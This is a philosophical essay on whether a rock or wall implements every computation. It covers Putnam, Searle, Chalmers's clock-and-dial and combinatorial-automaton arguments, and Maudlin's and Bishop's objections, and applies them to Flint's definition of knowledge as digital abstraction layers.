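The data-processing inequality applies here too, with the region's physical state as the data and the class as the conclusion. Regrouping states can select information the region already carries, but it cannot create any. A rock that stays in a sealed vault throughout the experiment, and whose state is independent of the ball's position, holds zero bits about the ball under every grouping. The triviality arguments about computation contain no comparable limit on regrouping.

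Selection still allows many layers. There are 256 possible yes-or-no questions about which of the three rooms are occupied, including two whose answers never vary. For each question, we can sort the eight possible records into a "yes" class and a "no" class. Because the record does not change, each of these groupings is a layer, so the recorder counts as knowing the answers to all 256 questions without having worked out any of them.

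The limit also applies only if the grouping is chosen without looking at the world. If somebody checks where the ball is and then labels the rock's present state "left" or "right" to match, the label carries a full bit about the ball, but that information came from the labeller. The class then depends on the ball through the labeller rather than through the rock, so the condition for the inequality fails.

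A tester can make the same mistake unintentionally by working from too few runs. A rock has so many physical states that it is unlikely to be in the same one twice. Suppose the ball is on the left in five runs and on the right in another five. After the runs, the tester puts every state the rock passed through in the "left" runs into one class and all other states into a second class. Across these ten runs, the class matches the ball's position and never changes within a run. The rock therefore appears to have a layer that holds one bit, but only because the tester chose the classes after seeing the states. In an eleventh run, the rock will almost certainly be in a state the tester has not seen, which falls into the second class wherever the ball is.

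Flint concluded that mutual information does not capture what we mean by the accumulation of knowledge, because turning observations into a usable model should count as a gain in knowledge. In the next post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) considered defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective goal-directed action. He found this definition incomplete as well, because an accurate map drawn aboard a ship that later sinks seems to be knowledge even though nobody ever acts on it.

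## Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Regrouping an object's physical states cannot create information about the world, but if Hilary Putnam was right, no similar limit applies to computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam claimed as a theorem that every ordinary open system implements every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that outside signals and forces can reach, such as a rock. Putnam had been a founder of functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation, whatever material it runs on. He aimed the theorem at the version of functionalism that describes this organisation as an automaton.

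### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam starts from two physical principles, which *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (Chrisley 1995) quotes in full. According to the Principle of Continuity, electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary without jumps, except possibly at scattered points such as the positions of particles. According to the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, an ordinary open system is never in the same physical state at two different times. Putnam holds this second principle because signals from natural clocks, such as the solar system or decaying atoms, reach every such system, and nothing can block gravity. The signals leave an "image" of the clock in the system, and the image changes over time. He claims only that the principle is true of ordinary objects, not that it is a law of physics.

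Suppose a rock is observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s₂ be the corresponding set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Putnam calls these sets interval states. Because the rock never repeats a physical state, no physical state belongs to two of them.

The automaton in Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, so in seven steps it runs ABABABA. Putnam defines two classes of the rock's physical states:

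a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Putnam then assigns a to A and b to B. The rock is in a during the first minute, in b during the second, and so on, which gives ABABABA. Because a and b are disjunctions (definitions joined by "or"), the states in s₁ need not resemble those in s₃.

According to Chalmers, a is a fixed set of arrangements of the rock's atoms, and the times serve only to pick out which arrangements belong to it. If the rock somehow returned to one of them next year, it would be in a again. He considers it a misreading to take a to mean "whatever state the rock is in during odd-numbered minutes", which would make its meaning change over time.

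For the simple mapping account, the proof could stop here. If one step lasts one minute, then whenever the rock was in a during this period, it was in b a step later, and vice versa. But Putnam also wanted to show that being in a causes the rock to go into b, and for this he needed the Principle of Continuity.

If a rock had the interior that the real rock had at 12:02 but the surface conditions that it had at 12:03, the clock's image would show 12:03 on the surface and 12:02 just beneath it. The fields would then jump across the whole surface, which the principle forbids. Putnam infers that the surface conditions at any moment fit only one of the interiors that the rock had during the seven minutes. Somebody with unlimited mathematical ability who knew those conditions and knew that the rock was in state a could work out its exact physical state. Given the laws of nature and the later surface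 conditions, this person could then calculate that the rock would go into state b.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's calculation uses the later surface conditions. These include everything that reaches the rock during the next minute, so the calculation relies on information about what happens after the rock is in a. In terms of the layer condition with inputs, Putnam has supplied the full physical detail of the input u, but a layer should need only the class of u.

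Chrisley objects that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak. Putnam's own example is a situation with only two possible courses of events. In one, a man called Smith drops a stone on a glass and his face twitches at the same moment. In the other, he does neither. The twitch then predicts the broken glass as reliably as the stone does, and Putnam holds that the formalism of mathematical physics does not distinguish the two relations. Chrisley replies that distinguishing them is the whole purpose of a concept of causation. This seems right, and it means that the proof still establishes the sequence of classes, but not that each class causes the next.

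### The same rock as a traffic light

The recipe works just as well for a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Keeping the same rock, the same seven minutes and the same interval states, we define

green = s₁ or s₄ or s₇

amber = s₂ or s₅

red = s₃ or s₆

The rock now implements both automata at once:

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
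|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red | green |

An automaton that takes a thousand steps would need intervals of 0.42 seconds instead of a minute, but the procedure would be the same. We run the automaton on paper, write down its states in order, and match them to the rock's interval states in the same order. A different rock or a wall would work equally well, because the procedure relies only on the fact that the interval states do not overlap.

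That fact matters, as the four-state system from the opening section shows. The system cycles through its states in order, so it is in state 1 at the first step and again at the fifth. To act as the traffic light, state 1 would have to count as green at the first step and amber at the fifth. Starting from a different colour does not help, because the system repeats every four steps and the light every three.

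### A pail of water and a wall

Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, mentions a 1970s forerunner of Putnam's argument that philosophers attribute to Ian Hinckfuss. Hinckfuss pointed out that a pail of water in the sun can be taken to implement the functional organisation of a human agent, under a suitable sorting of its states. The sun warms the water and stirs up currents, and an enormous number of molecules collide at every moment, so there are many states to sort. The example is not a proof, and it leaves open whether some sorting is always available or the water would match a person only by luck and for a short time. With Putnam's recipe, some sorting is always available for automata without inputs, provided that the water never repeats a state.

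The best-known example comes from Searle (1990), who claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he added, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle draws two general claims from the textbook definition of computation, both weaker than Putnam's theorem. The first is that every object is a digital computer under some description. The second is that for every program, some sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. Neither implies that a given pebble implements a given program, whereas Putnam's theorem implies that the pebble implements every finite automaton.

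Searle also gives no proof that the pattern exists. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, an account of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, describes the wall as so complicated inside that it quite probably contains a pattern matching the activity of a computer running a word processor, and cites Putnam's argument in support. But Putnam's argument does not depend on probability or on the wall's complexity. If we may group states freely, a pebble works as well as a large wall. Searle's remark about size makes more sense if the pattern must already exist among the molecules, since a larger wall would have more places where it could occur. Putnam's proof does not show that walls contain patterns of that sort.

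A word processor also responds to a typist, and Searle does not say what in the wall would count as pressing a key. Putnam's recipe could take a recording of one session, in which somebody types a particular letter, and pair each state of the computer with the wall's state at the corresponding moment. That pairing would not show what the wall would have done if the typist had pressed a different key.

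### What Putnam and Searle concluded

Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, and a rock implements every automaton, the rock would have a mind. Shagrir adds that a human brain would also implement every automaton, so a person should have every possible mind at once. Putnam also extended the argument to automata with inputs and outputs, and concluded that functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

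Searle drew a different conclusion, that we assign computations to physical objects rather than discover them there. He thought a stricter definition of computation, for instance one requiring causal relations among the program's states, could probably prevent walls from running WordStar. But this would not, in his view, solve the deeper problem that a physical state counts as a zero or a one only because somebody treats it as one. He compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. But something is a computer because zeros and ones are assigned to it, so in principle one could be made out of trained pigeons.

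Chrisley replies that whether something is interpreted as a computer depends on an observer, but whether it can be interpreted as one need not. Very many things can be interpreted as a particular 25-state Turing machine (an automaton with an unlimited tape to write on), but vastly more cannot if we constrain interpretation enough. The difference between the two groups is a fact about the things themselves.

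Searle accepts that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matches the steps of a text editor, just as we could find an object in nature with the shape of a chair. He denies only that the pattern would function as a computation, or the object as a chair, without somebody to use it. Flint's layers are patterns in this sense, so Searle can accept that they exist without an observer. His point is an objection to calling what they hold knowledge, much as Chris Leong's comment about frames of interpretation was. Putnam's recipe is a bigger problem for Flint because it makes the patterns themselves too easy to find.

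### The general scheme

Without the rock and the clock times, the argument runs as follows:

1. During the period in question, the system never returns to an earlier physical state.
2. Any set of physical states may count as one state of an automaton.
3. A system implements an automaton over a period if, during that period, its classes follow one another in the order that the automaton's rule prescribes.
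4. Therefore, the system implements every automaton without inputs.
5. There is an automaton without inputs such that whatever implements it has a mind.
6. Therefore, the system has a mind.

Putnam accepts the argument up to step 4 but rejects functionalism, and with it premise 5. Most of his critics dispute an earlier step.

Chrisley rejects premise 1. He argues that signals from two clocks may cancel each other out, and that a system might receive a steady stream of identical ticks and flip between two states. These are fair objections to Putnam's claim about all ordinary open systems, but they hardly apply to rocks, which contain so many moving atoms that an exact repetition within seven minutes is extremely unlikely. Chalmers accepts the premise for the sake of argument, because it would be troubling enough if only systems that never repeat implemented every automaton.

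The objection that Putnam's classes are unnatural is directed at premise 2. The states in s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ seem to have nothing in common except that somebody has listed them together. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The distinction would have to be objective, because whether something has a mind should not depend on which classes somebody prefers. Ordinary computers show why the distinction is hard to draw. An operating system may move a number from one part of memory to another while a program runs, so the state "the total is 5" covers arrangements of charge in different places. This state is a disjunction too, and nobody doubts that computers have it. Matthias Scheutz, whose work Shagrir discusses, nevertheless argues that the important constraint must be on how physical states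 are grouped, since without one Putnam's result might be recoverable.

Chrisley suggests a different limit on premise 2, based on complexity. Suppose somebody claims that a steel ball is running Mycin, an early program that advised doctors on infections, and supports this with a mapping whose description takes up a thousand times more disk space than Mycin. The person could use the mapping to answer any medical query Mycin can answer, but the answers would come from the mapping, not the ball. The traffic light example has the same defect on a small scale. To read the colour for 12:05 off the rock, we need a list of which physical states count as red, and we could write that list only by working out the traffic light's sequence ourselves.

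Chalmers's main objection is to premise 3, which is weaker than the strong conditionals he requires. Chrisley also rejects this premise, because he thinks a computational description should explain and predict. Putnam's classes describe the seven minutes only in retrospect. At 12:07 the rock enters physical states that are on neither list, and nobody can say whether they count as A or B until somebody extends the lists. Chrisley also gives the example of an animation of a Turing machine on a screen. The pictures appear in the right order, but one picture does not produce the next, so the screen only depicts a Turing machine.

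Chalmers also rejects premise 5, because he thinks an automaton without inputs is too simple to describe a mind. Chrisley doubts that step 4 would be a disaster even if it were true. People do not try to explain everything in computational terms, and he thinks computational explanations could still be useful where people do give them.

### Putnam's recipe and the layer condition

Steps 5 and 6 concern minds, but Flint's definition is vulnerable before those steps, because the recipe also produces digital abstraction layers if a grouping only has to meet the layer condition during a single run. Suppose the condition covers only the physical states the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:07, and a step lasts one minute. Then the classes a and b form a layer, with F as the rule that exchanges them, and the three colours form another.

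Now suppose a lamp in the next room is on during the odd-numbered minutes and off during the even ones. The rock is in class a exactly when the lamp is on. A tester who uses these seven minutes to estimate probabilities will find that the lamp is on with probability 4/7, an uncertainty of about 0.99 bits. The rock's class removes all of this uncertainty, so the rock appears to know whether the lamp is on.

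The lamp need not follow any pattern. If it goes on, on, off, on, off, off, on, using one class for each lamp setting no longer gives a layer, because "on" sometimes leads to "on" and sometimes to "off". But the tester can put each of the seven interval states in its own class. Then s₁ always leads to s₂, s₂ to s₃, and so on up to s₇, and each class goes with a single lamp setting. The layer again appears to hold 0.99 bits. The tester could also match the same seven classes to the digits of a seven-digit telephone number.

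As in the ten runs with the ball, the information is only apparent, because the tester already had the lamp's record. The layer itself fails for a different reason. A state in a class must lead to another state in a class, and the rock's classes meet this requirement only for the seven minutes as they actually happened. The rock leaves all of its classes at 12:07, and it would have left them sooner if a passing lorry had shaken the ground at 12:02. Whether the rock has these layers therefore depends on whether the requirement also covers the case in which the lorry came.

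## Requiring the right behaviour in cases that do not happen

Putnam's construction describes only what the rock did when the lorry did not come. Chalmers thinks the argument fails because it does not establish the strong conditionals he requires, which must hold however the system came to be in a state. He compares them with laws of nature. Gravity is a law because bodies with the right masses attract each other under any circumstances. If they did so only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call it a law.

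### Two ways the rock fails

Putnam's proof requires that the rock never repeat a state, which holds only if signals from clocks keep reaching it. But if those signals can affect the rock, so can the lorry, which could knock it out of state b.

Putnam could reply that the rock counts as being in b for a whole minute if it is in b when the minute starts. By the same rule, it counts as being in a for the whole first minute if it is in a when that minute starts. A lorry that passes ten seconds later could keep it from ever reaching b, so the transition from a to b would still be unreliable.

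The second failure concerns transitions that never happened. Suppose an automaton has four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → D. If it starts in A, it runs ABABABA, and Putnam can match this run to the rock's sequence of states. But his recipe does not assign physical states to C or D. We could pick some that the rock never entered, and the rule C → D would then hold only because the rock was never in C, like the earlier claim about the rock at 900 degrees. We would have no reason, though, to think that a rock put into C would go to D.

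Chalmers credits the computer scientist Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run. A calculator adding 2 and 2 never enters the states it would need to add 3 and 5, but we would not say that it implements addition if it could not enter them. Chalmers also answers the objection that a machine that alternates between states A and B forever does not need states C and D. He replies that an automaton often specifies what happens from several starting points, and that machines of practical interest do not usually visit all their states in one run.

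He therefore amends the definition. A physical system implements an automaton without inputs, over a given period, if there is a mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states such that:

1. Every state of the automaton has at least one physical state assigned to it.
2. For every transition P → Q in the automaton's rule, if the system is in a physical state assigned to P, this causes it to go into a physical state assigned to Q.

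The conditional in the second clause is a strong one.

In his book, Putnam had resisted the kind of counterfactual used in the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of causation. On that analysis, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a, and we test this by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam found similarity between worlds vaguer than what it was supposed to explain. Chalmers's conditionals avoid this problem because they cover all situations in which the system is in state a, or perhaps most of them, without ranking them by similarity. "Most" is somewhat vague, but any definition that real computers can meet must tolerate some accidents.

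### A clock and a dial

The amended definition excludes the classes Putnam defined, but Chalmers proves that it excludes little else. He finds that two ordinary components are enough for a system to meet it.

A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be put into any of an arbitrary number of states and stays there. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a dial, such as the marks on a rock, and probably a clock too. He claims that every physical system with both implements every automaton that has no inputs.

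To prove it, let [i, j] stand for all the physical states in which the clock is in its i-th state and the dial is in position j. The clock moves on and the dial does not, so [i, j] always leads to [i+1, j]. Let δ be the automaton's rule, so that δ(A) = B in the four-state example. Choose a starting state p₁ and follow the rule from there. If this leaves out some of the automaton's states, choose one of them as p₂ and follow the rule again, and so on until every state has come up. An automaton with n states needs at most n starting states, and so at most n dial positions. Now assign to [i, j] the state that the automaton reaches from pⱼ in i − 1 steps:

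f([i, j]) = δⁱ⁻¹(pⱼ).

The physical system goes from [i, j] to [i+1, j], and

f([i+1, j]) = δⁱ(pⱼ) = δ(f([i, j])),

so every physical transition matches the automaton's rule.

For the four-state automaton, two dial positions are enough, with A and C as the starting states:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B | A | … |
| Dial 2 | C | D | D | D | D | … |

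State B, for example, is the class containing [2, 1], [4, 1] and so on. If the dial is in position 1 throughout the actual run, C and D never occur. The conditionals about them are still true, and not merely by default, because if the dial had been in position 2 at the start, the system would have gone from C to D and stayed in D.

If the clock stops after its fifth state, [5, 1] counts as A but does not lead to anything that counts as B. Chalmers avoids this problem by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain. A clock that returns to its first state, like a wristwatch, would not work, just as the four-state system could not act as the traffic light. With the dial in position 2, the same reading would have to count first as C and later as D.

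A hammer will stop any real clock, so a sceptic might also say that no real clock runs "whatever happens around it". But a hammer will also stop any computer. If we excuse the computer because the circumstances are extraordinary, we have to excuse the clock too.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind for describing a mind, so he does not think the theorem threatens computational theories of mind. From any state, such an automaton follows a single path that ends in a loop. Different paths may join, but none divides. A person who went through one sequence of states, by contrast, would have gone through another if the world had treated them differently. A videotape of the person's life records the sequence but lacks this flexibility.

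One objection is that people who cannot see, hear or move seem to have no inputs or outputs. Chalmers answers that we should draw the boundary further in. If something stimulated such a person's optic nerve or visual cortex, their internal state would still change in the appropriate way.

### Layers of any kind

Flint's definition concerns knowledge, so he cannot set the theorem aside as Chalmers does. Chalmers does not apply the theorem to digital abstraction layers, but it extends to them easily. In a region that contains a clock and a dial, the physical law T takes [i, j] to [i+1, j], so the mapping f from the proof meets the layer condition, with f as the grouping g and δ as the rule F. The region therefore has a layer for every rule on a finite list of classes. Extending the condition to cases that did not occur rules out the layers obtained with Putnam's recipe for the rock, but other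 layers that are just as arbitrary meet the extended condition.

These layers cannot make the region know something about a ball that has never affected it, since regrouping states creates no information. But suppose the ball's position sets the dial at the start, to 1 for left and 2 for right. In the four-state layer, A and B now mean that the ball was on the left, and C and D mean that it was on the right, so the layer holds one bit about the ball's position. That bit can take part in almost any process, because we can choose the rule.

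This matters for attempts to repair the definition, which gave no credit for working something out, such as the two prime factors of a known product. A natural amendment would give credit when a region has a layer in which the working-out takes place. But a stone tablet with the product carved into it, next to a clock of the kind the theorem requires, has such a layer. The tablet is a dial, with one position for each product that somebody might have carved. Let F be the rule of a program that finds the primes, and let each product fix the program's starting state. The layer then goes through every step of the calculation and ends in a class that corresponds to the correct primes. If the tablet had carried a different product, the layer would have gone through the steps for that one.

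Nobody would say the tablet has found the primes, because we would need the grouping to read them off, and we would have to factorise the product ourselves before we could write the grouping down. Chrisley made a similar complaint about the steel ball and the medical program. Strong conditionals do not capture this complaint, because they constrain only what the system would do, not how much of the computation goes into the grouping.

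### Inputs and outputs

An automaton with inputs can branch. Its rule takes an input and a state, and gives a new state and an output. Implementing it requires a mapping for inputs and outputs as well as for internal states, and a strong conditional for each pair of input and state.

Putnam agrees that a rock does not implement every automaton that has inputs and outputs. The rock may have nothing that could serve as the right inputs and outputs, and we cannot assign these as freely as we assign internal states. He claims only that a system with a given relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same relation.

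Chalmers illustrates how much this would still imply with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other goes through a long calculation to decide whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at each step and zero at the end, whatever the answer. Nobody could tell them apart from the outside. If Putnam is right, the first machine carries out the second machine's calculation. Putnam concluded that functionalism would amount to behaviourism because the right behaviour would guarantee the right organisation.

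Putnam's proof uses his earlier method and has the same gap. Suppose a box behaves outwardly like the turnstile from the opening section, and we look for its "locked" and "unlocked" states in the readings of a clock inside it. On one occasion people insert a coin, push the bar and insert another coin. The turnstile should go through locked, unlocked, locked, unlocked, so we assign readings 1 and 3 to "locked" and 2 and 4 to "unlocked". But if the first person had pushed the bar instead of paying, the turnstile should have stayed locked, and the clock would still have moved to reading 2. Reading 2 would therefore have to count as both locked and unlocked.

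A different component solves the problem. Chalmers calls it an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. For the turnstile, starting from "locked", the assignment begins as follows:

| Inputs so far | State |
|---|---|
| none | locked |
| coin | unlocked |
| push | locked |
| coin, coin | unlocked |
| coin, push | locked |
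| push, coin | unlocked |
| push, push | locked |

Different histories lead to different lists, so no list has to be assigned to two states of the automaton. Each new input makes the list longer, and we can assign the longer list to whatever state the automaton's rule requires. If the automaton cannot reach some states from its starting state, a dial supplies other starting points, as before. So every system that has an input memory, a dial and the right relation between inputs and outputs implements the automaton, including all its strong conditionals.

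Real objects can meet these requirements. The machine that always outputs zero implements the prime-testing machine if we add a dial and a list of the numbers it has received. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but says we seem to be stuck with it. This result also means that two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket, which hardly separates functionalism from behaviourism.

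He adds a second argument for the same conclusion that does not need the camera or dial. By a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same relation between inputs and outputs both implement the same simplest automaton. For the two number machines, this is a single-state automaton that always outputs zero. Suppose also that when a system implements both a simple and a more elaborate automaton, each sufficient for its behaviour, its mental properties come only from the simple one. Then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, functionalists must either reject that principle or stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

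The input memory affects Flint's definition even more directly, because the layer condition does not constrain outputs. The disk of Flint's data recorder is an input memory, so we can group its possible records by the state that his model-building computer would have reached after receiving the same images. If that computer's states follow a rule that takes inputs, this grouping is a layer with the same rule. It gives the right result for every possible sequence of images until the disk is full.

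So the recorder has the model-builder's layer as well as its own. Looking for a layer that behaves like a model, even in cases that never arise, will not explain why the model-builder seems to know something the recorder does not.

One might object that the recorder's list of images, like the list in the zero machine, has no effect on what the system does. Chalmers considers requiring the states in question to be causally relevant to the system's behaviour. He leaves this option open but doubts it would succeed, because a genuine prime-tester that always outputs zero also has internal states that make no difference to its output. His own solution requires an automaton's states to have several parts, each matched by a separate part of the physical system.

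### Do unused possibilities matter?

Other philosophers object that requiring strong conditionals is too demanding. What a system would have done in other circumstances seems irrelevant to what it is doing now, and therefore to whether it is now in pain. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) developed this objection with an imaginary machine made of water troughs.

Suppose that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for a toothache. Maudlin begins with Klara, a machine that runs the program using a row of troughs as its memory, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. For this input, we can work out which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do to each. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to a trough, he uses two troughs joined by a pipe. A simple arm can then travel along the row and fill or empty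 each trough as Klara would have done.

The arm ignores what is in the troughs, so it is not running the program. To fix this, Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy still at the matching point in the program. If a trough's contents differ from what the arm's path assumes, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over. The whole device, called Olympia, now does what the program requires on any input. But on the original input no float moves, so all the copies stand still while the arm passes.

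Maudlin then puts a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, so that the gears would jam if the copy ever started. The metal touches nothing, and on the original input everything happens as before. But Olympia no longer has the right strong conditionals, so on the computational view she no longer runs the program and the toothache should disappear. Maudlin finds this incredible, because he holds that what somebody experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period. He concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

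Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, used a similar idea against Chalmers. Once we know a program's input, its branching rules reduce to a single path. Bishop imagines a conscious robot, R1, that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. We then delete, one branching point at a time, the instructions that R1 does not use with this input. The result is a robot, R2, that can only go through one fixed series of states. If R1 experiences red and R2 experiences nothing, the experience must fade or stop somewhere in between. But each step removes only instructions that the robot never carries out. Bishop finds it implausible that this could change what the robot feels, and concludes that R2 has the same experience as R1. Since any open system goes through such a series of states under Putnam's mapping, a rock must have the experience too.

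According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that R1 responds to its input, whereas R2 acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a case in which R1's camera breaks and its image memory permanently shows a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program and data are the same as before, so its experience should not change.

This reply is weaker than the first argument. The broken camera cuts R1 off from the world, but R1's program would still respond differently if the image memory held different numbers, whereas R2's would not. R1 is like the person who cannot see or hear, so Chalmers can again draw the boundary further in. R2 also differs from the rock. Even if deleting unused instructions leaves experience intact, R2 still has a program whose steps operate on stored data, while the rock has only states that we have matched to those steps.

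Bishop returns to the argument in *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026). He and Nasuto start from the premise that any physical system can be interpreted as carrying out any given computation over a finite interval. They infer that if computation were enough for consciousness, rocks, clouds and rivers could be conscious. Strong conditionals are meant to block this premise, so the inference depends on showing that unused possibilities are irrelevant. The argument about R1 and R2 is still the main support for that claim.

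Defenders of computational theories have answered in different ways. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. On this view, the computation does not need extra machinery like the motionless copies of Klara.

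Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, report a point of Klein's that supports the intuition behind the objection. Anaesthetics presumably work by blocking neurons that would have fired, not neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. But the paper also notes that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, counts inactive elements. In an artificial neural network, a unit with the value zero carries information just as other units do. So the objection has force for consciousness, but it does not settle the question.

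### Knowledge depends on what would have happened

The objection is much weaker against a definition of knowledge. Suppose a memory cell starts at "left", and a camera pulls a chain to switch it to "right" if a ball is on the right. When the ball is on the left, nothing moves. Now suppose the chain is so rusted that it would snap if pulled. When the ball is on the left, still nothing moves, and the cell still reads "left". If the ball is equally likely to be on either side, the cell holds one bit of information about its position with the working chain, but none with the rusted chain, because it would then read "left" wherever the ball is.

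Maudlin also describes rusting chains in Olympia, and accepts that a sound chain transmits information while a rusted one does not, though neither moves. He takes this as a reason to deny that consciousness depends on information processing, but we want a definition of knowledge to distinguish the two chains. A driver learns nothing from a fuel gauge stuck at "full", even when the tank happens to be full. Mutual information already accounts for cases that do not happen, because it is defined over all the readings that might have occurred.

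The layer condition has a similar purpose. Flint wanted information that lasts and that a system can use, so it matters whether a memory would survive a small disturbance, even if none occurs. Two regions with the same activity may therefore differ in what they know, which is not a problem here.

Bishop leaves room for this distinction in *Dancing with Pixies*, in reply to an objection from the computer scientist Peter Fletcher. Bishop discusses a machine that decides whether a string of symbols belongs to a simple language. Fletcher argued that going through the right states for one string is not enough to recognise it, because recognition also depends on what the machine would have done with other strings. Bishop allows that this may be true of recognition and of understanding a language, and denies only that it is true of experience.

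Maudlin grants that intelligence and understanding seem to depend on dispositions more than toothaches do, but points out that people exercise these capacities in particular acts. It seems absurd that Olympia solves a problem intelligently when the pieces of metal are out of the way and stupidly when they are in place, although she does the same things either way. This is a fair challenge to a theory of intelligent action. But a definition of what a region knows does not have to account for how well the region performed on one occasion, so the pieces of metal can affect what the region knows under such a definition.

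## Automata with many parts

The arguments that use the clock, the dial and the input memory all rely on the states of a finite-state automaton having no parts. We may therefore assign any collection of physical states to each one, however scattered. Chalmers removes this freedom by giving the states an internal structure. The overall state of a computer or a brain consists of many smaller states that affect one another, and he thinks a description of what it computes should include them.

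### States with components

A combinatorial state automaton has a state made up of a list of components, each with a finite number of possible values. Its rule specifies how each component's next value depends on the present values of all the components and on any inputs. Chalmers compares the components to the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A physical system implements the automaton if we can divide it into separate regions, one for each component, and map each region's physical states to its component's values so that every joint transition holds as a strong conditional.

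Consider an automaton with two components, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. The next x equals the present y, and the next y is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Present x, y | Next x, y |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If we ignore the components, this is a four-state automaton without inputs, and a clock and a dial implement it. Dial position 1 gives the cycle of three states, and dial position 2 gives the state that never changes.

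The two-component version is much harder to satisfy. If we read x from the clock and y from the dial, y can never change, because the dial stays where it is. Suppose we use two clocks instead, and count the successive readings of the first as x = 0, 1, 1 and those of the second as y = 1, 1, 0, with both sequences repeating. If the clocks start together, they match the automaton's run. But the conditionals also cover the case in which the first clock is at its first reading (x = 0) and the second is at its third (y = 0). The automaton should then stay at x = 0, y = 0, but the first clock moves on to a reading that counts as x = 1.

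No other grouping of the readings solves this problem, because a region that changes independently of its neighbour cannot implement a component whose next state depends on that neighbour. The first clock's next reading depends only on its current reading, but the next x must equal y, which can be 0 or 1 whatever the first clock reads.

The number of joint transitions grows quickly with the number of components. Two components with two values each give four transitions, 20 give 1,048,576, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real machines can have this many transitions because each part follows a short local rule. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its eight neighbours, and these nine on-or-off values have 512 possible combinations.

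### A record in every region

Chalmers asks whether the input-memory trick could still work. Suppose each of three regions keeps its own list of inputs, so that input I changes the state [a, b, c] to [aI, bI, cI]. This fails, as the two clocks did, because the first component's next value usually depends on the other two, but the record aI contains no information about b or c.

To avoid this, every region would have to record the contents of every region, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each record then determines the whole previous state, so we can work out which value to assign to the record. But the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. With n components, they grow by a factor of n at each step.

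In our two-component example, suppose each region starts with a single symbol. After 84 steps, the two records would contain about 3.9 × 10²⁵ symbols between them, while a kilogram of quartz has only about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. An automaton with a thousand components would exceed that number in eight steps. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial automaton does so because its parts really interact in the right way.

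He is less happy with how his definition handles systems that are merely logically possible. An object that grew without limit would meet the definition, although it seems to have the wrong causal structure. He suggests requiring that a uniform mechanism underlie each of the automaton's transitions, but leaves the details open. The calculation also does not rule out small, short-lived false implementations, since an object with room for the records could pass as an implementation for a few dozen steps.

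### Digital layers with parts

We can impose the same requirement on digital abstraction layers. Let sᵢ be the physical state of part i, and let gᵢ be a grouping of that part's states. The condition becomes

gᵢ(T(s)ᵢ) = Fᵢ(g₁(s₁), …, gₙ(sₙ)) for every part i.

This rules out the stone tablet that seemed to factorise the number carved into it. A program that looks for prime factors might keep a trial divisor in one place and a remainder in another, and each value affects the other. The digits on the tablet and the clock beside it do not affect each other, so they cannot serve as the divisor and remainder. If the model-building computer's memory cells depend on one another, the data recorder no longer shares a layer with it either, because the recorder's images are stored side by side on the disk without affecting each other.

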